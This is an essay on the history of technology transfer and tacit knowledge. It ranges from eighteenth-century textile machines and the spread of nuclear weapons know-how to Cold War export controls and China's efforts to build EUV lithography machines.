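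Hiring a skilled worker didn't guarantee that the skill would spread. In 1733 the founders of the colony of Georgia brought over Mary Jane Camuse, an experienced spinner from Piedmont, because they hoped to produce silk there. She refused to cooperate in the way they had expected. Bertucci (2019) finds that she certainly slowed down Georgia's silk industry, but thinks it would be an exaggeration to blame her for its failure. How an employer organised the work also mattered. In *Technology Transfers and Organization*, Hutková (2017) studied the English East India Company's attempt to bring Piedmontese silk reeling to Bengal between the 1750s and 1790s, and argues that tacit knowledge is cheaper to transfer when a firm centralises production.

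### The jenny and the mule in Philadelphia

Joseph Hague, the Philadelphia mechanic who could not assemble an imported spinning mule in 1783, had already built a spinning jenny, a simpler machine. He sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and had built the jenny in Philadelphia by the end of 1775. He could easily have seen jennies in England, but Samuel Crompton didn't finish inventing the mule until 1779, so Hague had never seen one running unless he had gone back in between. We can't tell how much of his failure with the mule was due to its complexity and how much to his lack of experience with it.

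In 1820, 37 years after that first mule arrived, mules were still uncommon in the area. Jeremy could identify the type of machine for 5,728 of the region's roughly 28,000 spindles. Of those, 820 were on mules and 2,760 were on jennies. Price was one reason. Jeremy notes that a woollen manufacturer would have preferred mules if he could afford them and find people to work them.

British experts disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. In evidence to Parliament in 1824 and 1825, London engineers led by Henry Maudslay said that the French could copy the improved textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that a copyist needed a full-size machine and that even a model wasn't enough. The Manchester millwright William Fairbairn said that the French had obtained English machines and still "failed in setting them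 to work".

Jeremy sides mostly with the manufacturers. The London engineers had built very little textile machinery, and Maudslay was a pioneer of precision tools for cutting metal, so he probably overestimated what people without such tools could do. Maudslay's view became more realistic once foreigners had the tools, because much of the skill of shaping a part accurately was built into them.

### Lasers and sapphire

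Historians can seldom find out exactly what an eighteenth-century mechanic knew, but the sociologist Harry Collins could question scientists who were still trying to copy one another. In the early 1970s, several British laboratories were building TEA lasers, a design that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. These lasers produce powerful pulses of infrared light by passing an electric discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure. Collins interviewed the British scientists and traced where each group had got its information.

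*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported that no laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone, or with advice from a go-between who had never built one. The groups that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, though even that didn't always help.

Collins later described one of the details the written sources had missed. A wire between the electrical components had to be short or the laser wouldn't work, and at first even people with working lasers didn't know this. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser got the length right without realising that it mattered. Someone working from a circuit diagram could easily get it wrong, because the diagram shows what a wire connects but not how long it is.

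The study covered only a handful of laboratories, and the ones with good contacts may also have been better in other ways. But the laboratories all had trained physicists, suitable equipment and unrestricted access to the papers.

A slower case involved sapphire. Physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors want materials that keep vibrating for a long time after being struck, a property measured by the quality factor, or Q. A group in Moscow measured a very high Q for sapphire in about 1980. Western laboratories couldn't repeat the result until 1999, when a group at the University of Glasgow succeeded after Russian and Scottish scientists had visited one another's laboratories. The scientists hung the crystal from a fine thread with a little grease on it, and one way to apply the right amount was to run the thread across the bridge of the nose. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*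 (Collins, 2001) describes the episode.

Collins attributes the twenty-year delay only partly to missing skill. Western scientists had also doubted the Russian figure, and a group that doesn't believe a result has little reason to keep trying to reproduce it. He suggests that scientific papers should say how hard an experiment was to get working, so that others know how long to persist.

### When a copy works without its makers

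Kelly and colleagues point out that any moderately competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny. In April 1775 a Philadelphia magazine printed an illustration and specification of a jenny by a local builder, Christopher Tully, with several improvements over the version James Hargreaves had patented in England in 1770. The water frame, by contrast, created a demand for watchmakers, clockmakers and makers of mathematical instruments, as the Manchester spinner John Kennedy recalled in 1815. A 1799 insurance policy for one textile mill valued its "clockmaker's work", meaning the machinery, at £950, and the "millwright's work" that supplied the power at £350.

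Four things made the jenny easy to copy. Its parts were simple, so small errors did little harm. Someone who watched it for an hour could see what each part did. Trial and error was practical, since a bad part wasted only some wood and an afternoon. Most towns already had people with the skill to build it. The other cases lacked at least one of these advantages.

| What outsiders tried to copy | Parts | Was everything important visible? | Cost of a failed attempt | Skill already available |
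|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenny, Philadelphia | Simple, mostly wood | Yes | Low | Carpenters, and Hague |
| Silk mill, England | Many moving parts | No, warmth and damp mattered | A mill beside a river | A few silk workers |
| Crucible steel, Sheffield | Few | No | Fuel and a ruined batch | Plenty |
| Crucible steel, France | Few | No | Fuel and a ruined batch | Little experience with coal |
| TEA laser, Britain | Standard electrical parts | No, nobody suspected the wire | Moderate | Good physicists, new to this laser |

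The two rows for steel differ only in the last column, which suggests that local skill can make up for much that an outsider can't see. Local skill is also the condition most likely to change. Jeremy finds that an informed mechanic was essential when a technology first arrived, but that once Americans had adopted and adapted it, later improvements could reach them through drawings, models and machines. The time taken to make the first copy is therefore a poor guide to how long the next will take.

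### Is "tacit" only another word for "unwritten"?

A sceptic could object that most of these examples can be written down as instructions, so a thief who also stole the right notes would need no help from anyone. "Heat the mill", "keep the wire short" and "grease the thread" are explicit, like the rule about gloves for assembling centrifuges.

The objection is right about many cases, and Collins later accepted a version of it. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes three kinds of knowledge: what people could write down but haven't, bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle, and what people pick up only by living among those who have it, such as how to speak a language naturally. The short wire belongs to the first kind.

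But people can only write down a detail if they have noticed that it matters. Those who had always used short wires had no reason to mention them, and researchers whose laser didn't work couldn't tell which unmentioned detail was to blame. Written instructions also don't replace practice. The French potter Bernard Palissy spent ten years learning to make Italian-style enamel, because the clay, the thickness of the pot, the enamel, the fire and the position in the kiln all affected the result. A good recipe would have saved him many of those years, but he would still have had to learn to manage a kiln.

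The distinction affects how long the protection lasts. An unwritten detail can delay imitators for twenty years until someone reveals it in one conversation. The need for practised skill delays each new group until its members are trained, unless they can hire someone who has the skill or buy a machine that makes it unnecessary.

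## How did nuclear weapons know-how spread, and what slowed it?

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is either plutonium from a reactor or uranium enriched in its rarer isotope. The United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, whose bomb designers worked at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The project fenced its sites, censored mail and told most staff only about their own part of the work, but Soviet intelligence still had a detailed description of the bomb a month before the first one exploded.

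### What reached Moscow, and when

Soviet physicists were studying nuclear chain reactions before they received any stolen information. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain in 1940. Peierls also based a secret memorandum on that work, and the memorandum started the British bomb project. He later recalled having wondered whether to publish the paper.

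The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted the Soviet work. That October a spy in London passed on a secret report in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it for almost a year. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, joined its bomb research and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he admitted to having spied since 1942. The timeline below also draws on the Nuclear Museum's history of the Soviet programme and on a 1995 newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

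| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | The British report on the feasibility of a bomb reaches Moscow |
| September 1942 | Stalin orders a small research project |
| Late 1942 | Igor Kurchatov, soon to be its scientific head, first reads the stolen papers |
| 1944 to 1945 | Fuchs passes on Los Alamos findings about plutonium |
| June 1945 | Fuchs hands over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
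| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests that bomb |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin makes a Soviet bomb the state's highest priority |
| December 1946 | Soviet scientists achieve their first chain reaction |
| Autumn 1948 | The first Soviet production reactor runs satisfactorily |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |

Investigators discovered the theft too late to limit the damage. American codebreakers linked wartime Soviet messages to Fuchs in August 1949, the month of the Soviet test, according to the Nuclear Museum. MI5 began investigating him in September, and he confessed in January 1950. By his own account, he had been spying for about seven years before he was caught.

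Other spies stayed hidden for longer. The FBI learned about Oscar Seborer, who had also worked at Los Alamos, in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union (Los Alamos National Laboratory website). *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identifies him as the fourth Soviet spy there. Only two of the four were publicly known until 1995, so for 45 years even a careful historian of this closely studied laboratory would have missed half the spies now known.

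The Soviet test also surprised American forecasters. A monitoring system detected radiation on 3 September, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, *International History of the Atomic Monopoly*). In 1946, CIA analysts had expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their forecast had become less accurate by December 1947, when they thought a bomb doubtful before 1953 (*CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*).

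In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin blames some of the confusion on forecasters who didn't say what they were forecasting. "Five years" could mean the time until the Soviet Union understood the bomb, tested one or had a stockpile. People who said five years in 1945 were often still saying it in 1948. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave Congress estimates of up to 20 years. He knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on the project, but seems not to have accounted for it.

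### Why a stolen design took four years

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Kurchatov had originally promised one in 1947, so the programme was two years behind its own schedule, even though its speed shocked Washington.

Much of the delay came from a shortage of uranium. The Americans and their allies controlled 97% of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, and in August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get its own. In 1946 it found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied. The Soviet programme grew from perhaps a thousand people before Hiroshima to more than 600,000 by 1951. About half of those 600,000 were searching for uranium or mining it, and more than 200,000 worked in construction.

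Uranium isn't rare, so the monopoly on it didn't last. Few people had looked for uranium before the war, when it was used mainly as a yellow pigment. Groves had bought up the known supply, which delayed the Soviet Union but could not stop it from prospecting.

The Soviet engineers also had to learn to run the plants described in the stolen papers. Dennis writes that they had to reinvent processes and practices the Americans had already worked out. Kurchatov hid the source of his information to protect the spies. He shared some of the intelligence with Khariton, but many of their colleagues believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and they admired Kurchatov for his scientific intuition. The secrecy must have made the theft less valuable, since most of the people doing the work could not study the documents themselves.

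Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought it saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). For Fuchs's contribution, the Nuclear Museum reports an expert estimate of one to two years, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites one of six months to two years. If these are right, the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951 without Fuchs's help, within the CIA's original range.

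Nobody can check such estimates directly, and the people closest to the events had reputations to protect. In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the Soviet bomb. The scientists responded by publishing the secret record, which showed how many questions the stolen papers had left unanswered. Flerov was one of those scientists, so his figure may be too low.

One lucky find of uranium may have helped the Soviet bomb program about as much as the best-placed spy in the Manhattan Project did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

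Britain had better access to the know-how than the Soviet Union did, but it tested its first bomb three years later, in October 1952. Several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, and after the war Fuchs headed the physics department at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. The United States cut off cooperation in 1946. Still, if lack of experience in bomb design had been the main obstacle, Britain should have finished first. Stalin's advantage was that he could force a ruined economy to put the bomb ahead of everything else. Gordin gives the same reason for Groves overestimating how long the Soviet Union would take.

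### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) put much more weight on skill. They accept that the physics is in textbooks and will not disappear, but argue that designing and building a weapon also takes judgement that people acquire by working with experienced designers. If all design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, this skill would be lost. The weapons would then have been uninvented in a qualified sense, since a later generation could recover the skill, but only through something like the original process of invention.

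During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because Wigner thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers. Dennis adds that the laboratories took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer.

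The second American weapons laboratory, founded at Livermore in California in 1952, had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two tests failed. One didn't knock over the tower holding the device. Livermore was deliberately trying new kinds of design, which makes these failures weaker evidence that written records aren't enough. It might have done much better copying an existing design.

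MacKenzie and Spinardi's other main evidence is that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Gordin also notes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. But these totals include the time needed to find uranium and build plants. The Soviet production reactor only began to work properly in the autumn of 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb within a year. The bomb designers could learn most of what they still needed to know while waiting for plutonium. A missing skill delays a project only if it takes longer to acquire than everything else the project needs. Lack of skill at running reactors probably did cause delay, because problems with plutonium production held up the whole programme.

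MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude weapon reasonably quickly, and think South Africa did this to some extent, so their thesis is mostly about the reliable, sophisticated weapons that established nuclear powers build. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, has since broadened the idea from uninventing a weapon to "unmaking" the complex that produces it. Unmaking includes the loss of tacit knowledge, but also dismantling materials and institutions and removing the political reasons for having nuclear weapons. This version is easier to defend, because these other changes would still make rearmament slow if tacit knowledge mattered less than MacKenzie and Spinardi thought.

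### The Nth Country experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources, as an "Nth country" trying to join the nuclear powers might. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2025), the physicists could use any open literature and get unclassified help with computing. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that the physicists might learn from a raised eyebrow that they were on the wrong track. That kind of personal contact had helped the laser builders in Collins's study.

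The physicists expected to take a year and took nearly three, for a total of about three person-years of work. Nobody built the weapon. In April 1967, the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", in which its staff used secret computer programs that the physicists never had to calculate how the design would have performed.

The experiment's result is less clear than its fame suggests. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, told the physicists their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points to unredacted fragments of an internal critique. The laboratory's calculations differed from the physicists' predictions, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein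 suspects that the bomb would have been far weaker than Hiroshima's, and that citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design is close to misleading.

The papers released in 2025 favour the more generous reading. Frank told officials in a classified briefing that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". But the details that would settle the question are still secret.

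If the design was sound, it weakens the uninvention thesis. The three physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published research that Los Alamos lacked in 1943. Much of what the first designers had to discover was explicit knowledge by 1964, so a future generation would not have to rediscover it. But the flaw the reviewers found was misplaced confidence, and knowing how far to trust a calculation is the kind of judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi say takes years to acquire.

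Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but little understanding. The design also cost less than producing the plutonium. A colleague estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million to build, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

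### Where countries found skilled people

States that wanted nuclear weapons have mostly sent their own people abroad to train and then brought them home, whereas eighteenth-century France recruited British artisans. Carrigan finds this pattern of training abroad in almost every successful programme, from Britain, France and China in the 1950s to Pakistan and India. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads had trained at Argonne, an American nuclear laboratory. Such training was largely in peaceful technology, and often came through programmes that the host countries had set up to share it.

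When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would leave for countries such as Libya or North Korea, and paid many of them to work on peaceful projects at home. The feared exodus never happened, but Russia was meanwhile training Iranians at its reactor sites, hundreds of them by 2003. Carrigan argues that governments watching for departing experts should also have watched for foreign students arriving to train.

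There are exceptions. The Soviet Union took about 200 specialists from Germany after the war, and one of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was so useful in producing uranium metal that he was made a Hero of Socialist Labour. Iran also appears to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist, according to Dennis. But Riehl joined a large programme that already had capable physicists. A few foreign experts are much less help to a country without capable scientists for them to teach.

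### The centrifuges of Almelo

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing the fissile material as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. One way to produce it is to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that separate its isotopes by spinning very fast.

Western centrifuge technology owed much to what Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, remembered of his centrifuge work in the Soviet Union, where he had been taken as a prisoner of war. He left in 1956 and joined a German firm. At a conference the next year he realised how advanced his Soviet team's machines were, and he later patented the technology (Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*). A report he wrote in 1960 eventually helped engineers in Iraq.

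In the early 1970s, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their centrifuge work in a company called Urenco, with a plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors. Security was loose. The centrifuge building had a snack shop, and workers without full clearance often passed through. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that colleagues saw nothing unusual about Khan being there with a notebook.

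Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and the country enriched its first uranium in 1978. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, although it could probably have done so much sooner. Khan's position was a little like Samuel Slater's in Rhode Island, since he had seen the machines and knew the people who made the parts. Unlike most smugglers of British machinery, he also had a government willing to pay for years of failed attempts.

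According to press reports cited by Dennis, in 1982 China gave Pakistan plans for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a weapon.

Libya had money but very few people who could use what it bought. Khan's network, by then selling know-how and equipment for profit, began supplying Libya with centrifuges in 1997 and promised it a nearly complete weapons industry. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Dennis doubts that anybody in the country could have operated the equipment, and points out that Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked. Libya had absorbed almost no know-how by Wilkins's test, which is whether a business could survive its foreign technicians leaving.

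Dutch authorities discovered Khan's theft fairly soon. A court convicted him in his absence in 1983, though an appeal court overturned the verdict on a procedural point. His sales to other countries stayed hidden much longer, and he admitted to them only in 2004. At a Wilson Center event, the researcher Jeffrey Lewis argued that the customers' programmes escaped notice because most Western experts believed until the mid-1990s that centrifuges were too complex for developing countries.

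Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, questions whether theft was necessary at all. He studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Some, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

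Kemp argues that the technology stood still while everyone's general engineering improved. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Something similar had happened with textile machines once precision tools spread across Europe. Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is managing a research and development programme. He gives Libya, and possibly Iraq, as examples of states whose own institutions held them back.

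By contrast, *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, treats Pakistan, Iran and North Korea as dependent on foreign suppliers because they could not make centrifuges themselves. Both accounts may be partly right, because a country that could build centrifuges may still buy them to save time. Kemp's count includes countries with strong engineering industries, whose success doesn't show how long Pakistan would have needed without Khan. If Pakistan could have built a simple machine alone in ten or fifteen years, export controls on centrifuge parts could still delay a similar country, though not indefinitely.

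### Secrecy, materials and skill

The table counts a bomb as working when a country first tested it, and a centrifuge as working when the country announced that it had enriched uranium or is known to have done so. The centrifuge dates are the ones usually given in general histories and are less certain than the bomb dates.

| Country | What it copied or bought | Originator's first use | Escape date (lag) | Working date (lag) | Main causes of delay after escape |
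|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | American plutonium bomb | July 1945 | June 1945 (none) | 1949 (4 years) | Uranium, plants and skill at running them |
| Britain | American plutonium bomb | July 1945 | Before July 1945, as a partner (none) | 1952 (7 years) | Plants, money and the end of American help |
| Pakistan | Urenco centrifuge | About 1972 | 1974–75 (2 to 3 years) | 1978 (about 6 years) | Parts and skill |
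| Iran | Centrifuge derived from Urenco's | About 1972 | 1987 (about 15 years) | 2006 (about 34 years) | Skill, parts and politics |
| Libya | Centrifuges derived from Urenco's | About 1972 | 1997 (about 25 years) | Never | Skill and organisation |

Secrecy accounts for very little of the Soviet delay. Fuchs delivered the design before the Americans had tested it, and the earlier British report lay unused in Moscow because the government was occupied with the war. American secrecy probably slowed Britain more, since after 1946 its engineers could no longer ask their former colleagues how they had solved a problem. The long time it took for designs to reach Iran and Libya may reflect when each country sought a supplier as much as how well anyone guarded the designs.

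The Soviet Union took four years after Hiroshima to build its own bomb, and most of that time went to getting the materials. Skill mattered more for the countries that bought centrifuges from Khan's network, because the network could ship machines but not experienced operators. Iran had all the materials it needed to make centrifuges, but many of them failed because workers had assembled them with bare hands. Libya is the clearest case of missing skill, since it bought the equipment but could not use it.

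## Which secrets lasted, and how fast does know-how leak on average?

Know-how is usually harder to steal than it looks from famous leaks like those of Klaus Fuchs and Abdul Qadeer Khan. Secrets that lasted for decades or centuries are evidence of this, and so are surveys of ordinary firms.

### Silk, glass and porcelain

The dates in the table are the ones usually given in general histories, and the earliest are approximate.

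| Know-how | First use | Escaped to | Escape date (lag) | What ended the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silk farming | By about 2700 BC | Byzantine Empire | About AD 552 (over 3,000 years) | Monks smuggled out silkworm eggs |
| Chinese porcelain | About AD 600 to 700 | Saxony | 1708 (about 1,000 years) | Europeans rediscovered the method |
| Venetian clear glass | About 1450 | Antwerp | 1540s (about 90 years) | Glassmakers emigrated |
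| Meissen porcelain | 1708 | Vienna | 1717 to 1719 (about 10 years) | A rival hired Meissen's staff |

The figure for silk is the time silk farming took to reach Europe. Chinese emigrants had taken it to Korea many centuries earlier, and it had reached Japan by about AD 300 and the Central Asian kingdom of Khotan by the fifth century. Huge numbers of Chinese farmers knew how to raise silkworms, so this was never a closely held secret. Europeans lacked the worms and anyone who had raised them. The monks supplied both, since they had lived in a silk-producing country. Because silkworms breed, one successful smuggling trip was enough to end the monopoly for good.

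Venice moved its glass furnaces to the island of Murano in 1291, mainly because of the risk of fire. The move also made the glassmakers easier to watch, and the republic forbade them to work abroad. Enough left anyway that Antwerp was making Venetian-style glass by the 1540s. The Florentine priest Antonio Neri published the recipes in 1612, long after emigrant glassmakers had carried them across Europe. In 1665 the French minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert recruited Murano mirror-makers to Paris, but they kept their methods from French workers and most soon went home. France's mirror industry succeeded partly because glassmakers in Normandy already knew how to make good mirrors.

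Porcelain needs a white clay called kaolin and a kiln much hotter than European potters were used to. The ruler of Saxony, Augustus the Strong, kept the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger in custody until he and the scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus worked out the method by experiment. Augustus set up a factory at Meissen in 1710 and let very few people learn the whole process. A factory in Vienna hired two of them within a few years. One, the kiln master Samuel Stölzel, reportedly spoiled much of the Vienna factory's stock before returning to Meissen in 1720, but the factory survived.

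The French royal porcelain factory at Sèvres bought the recipe in 1761 but couldn't use it properly until prospectors found kaolin, the clay it required, near Limoges in 1768.

China's secrets probably lasted much longer than Meissen's because few Europeans could get to China to see the work themselves. Meissen was only a few days' travel from Vienna, and by the eighteenth century several European courts badly wanted porcelain.

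### Copying computers under CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. It lasted 45 years without a treaty. Galeev and Sastry describe in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* how Soviet agencies smuggled in Western mainframes and supercomputers throughout that time, usually through third countries.

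In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. It largely gave up on its own designs, partly because copies could run the many existing programs for IBM machines. The first copies went into production in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet chip designers similarly took American chips apart and reproduced them.

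A copyist who needs eight years to reproduce each generation will always be eight years behind. If computers double in performance for the same price every two years, that lag is a constant 16-fold gap in performance. The gap closes only if the copyist gets faster or the originator slows down.

The Soviet Union never closed the gap. In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) mainly blame the Soviet system rather than CoCom. Soviet agencies mostly acquired finished products, without the skills needed to develop, run and maintain them. Getting the hardware was almost trivial compared with finding and organising the engineers, programmers, analysts and managers that a modern computing centre needed. Soviet organisations also competed for the same machines. According to Galeev and Sastry, a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and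 the Soviet Olympic Committee might all want the same IBM computer.

Galeev and Sastry think CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although they also call its results mixed. Duncan Weldon, writing for Engelsberg Ideas, considers the Cold War controls more successful than Britain's bans on exporting machinery. But Levin and colleagues point out that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect found little evidence that it was large.

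The best evidence for their view is that the gap persisted even though the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and didn't tighten them again for about ten years. If the controls had been the main obstacle, the Soviet Union should have caught up somewhat in the 1970s. The test is imperfect, because the most advanced computers were still restricted and ten years may be too short to rebuild an industry that had just committed itself to copying.

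CoCom may also have mattered more for limiting Soviet access to people than to machines. Galeev and Sastry note that the Soviet Union had very little access to Western computer engineers. Two exceptions, the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, made breakthroughs there. The Soviet Union caused much of this isolation itself, since few foreign engineers wanted to move there and it could not run recruitment programmes like China's later ones.

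### China and extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography is the step in chip-making that prints circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. In these machines, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, which creates a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors that take months to make focus the light it emits. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019.

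Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV lithography machines to China since 2019. Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The article relied on anonymous sources, but in October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior executive at Huawei, confirmed that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

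Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and people close to the project told Reuters that it would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were Chinese-born and had recently retired, which left them freer to take such work. They received false names and identity cards to use inside the laboratory. China's recruitment drive for chip experts, which began in 2019, offered signing bonuses that started at between $420,000 and $700,000. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology.

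The project also has about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk. They earn a bonus for each component they reassemble. Other people may be able to learn some of the workers' tacit knowledge from the recordings, but not how to make a part that nobody in China knows how to manufacture.

In June 2026 American officials told ASML they suspected that a complete EUV machine had reached China, but they have published no evidence. ASML denied it, arguing that a 180-tonne machine needing constant servicing could hardly be moved or run without the company noticing (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, argue that a stolen machine would help Chinese engineers understand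 individual components, but that they would not learn from it how to make thousands of interdependent processes work together, or gain access to ASML's suppliers.

China's hardest problem seems to be optics. Reuters's sources said the prototype lagged mainly because the laboratory couldn't get optical systems like those made by the German firm Zeiss. The light source is also weak. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt source in October 2026. ASML's production machines use several hundred watts.

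Forecasts of when China will succeed differ widely, partly because they refer to different events:

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters's sources | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Analysts at the bank UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's machine | Not within a decade |

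Except for the first two, which disagree by two years, these forecasts could all turn out to be right, because a prototype could print a few working chips in 2030 and still be many years from running day and night in a factory. UBS based its view on patents, which suggested that China's light source and laser technology was about where ASML's had been in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Korean experts interviewed in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years. One of them said that China had announced an older type of lithography machine a few years earlier, and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

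Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV, is a useful comparison because China could legally buy the machines for most of their history. In the mid-2000s, ASML began selling immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. The Netherlands restricted the more advanced ones only from 2023. Yet China didn't start mass-producing its own until 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). The plan was to make about five that year and 20 the next. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the leading Chinese machine still uses Zeiss lenses.

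Chinese firms owned and operated the machines for about twenty years without learning to build them. But they had little reason to try while they could buy better machines from ASML, and the export bans have changed that. Research Weldon cites on earlier American restrictions found that Chinese firms cut off from a Western product usually spent more on research and obtained more patents. The long DUV lag may therefore overstate how long Chinese firms will take to build EUV machines.

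### What surveys of ordinary firms found

Most industrial secrets are much easier to copy than an EUV machine. In Mansfield's 1985 survey of American firms, the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. Rivals usually learned that a firm had decided to develop it 12 to 18 months after the firm made that decision. Developing a major product often takes three years or more, so competitors would typically know what a firm was working on well before it had anything to sell.

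If "generally" means that more than half of the firms' detailed secrets leaked in the first year, the leakage rate was above 50% a year. At that rate, fewer than one in eight would stay secret for three years. The Defense Science Board's guess for military secrets came to only about 20% a year. Ordinary firms have weaker security than the Pentagon, and their engineers move between competitors and share suppliers and customers.

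Copying a rival's product takes more than knowing how it works. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. About 60% of the successful patented products had an imitator within four years.

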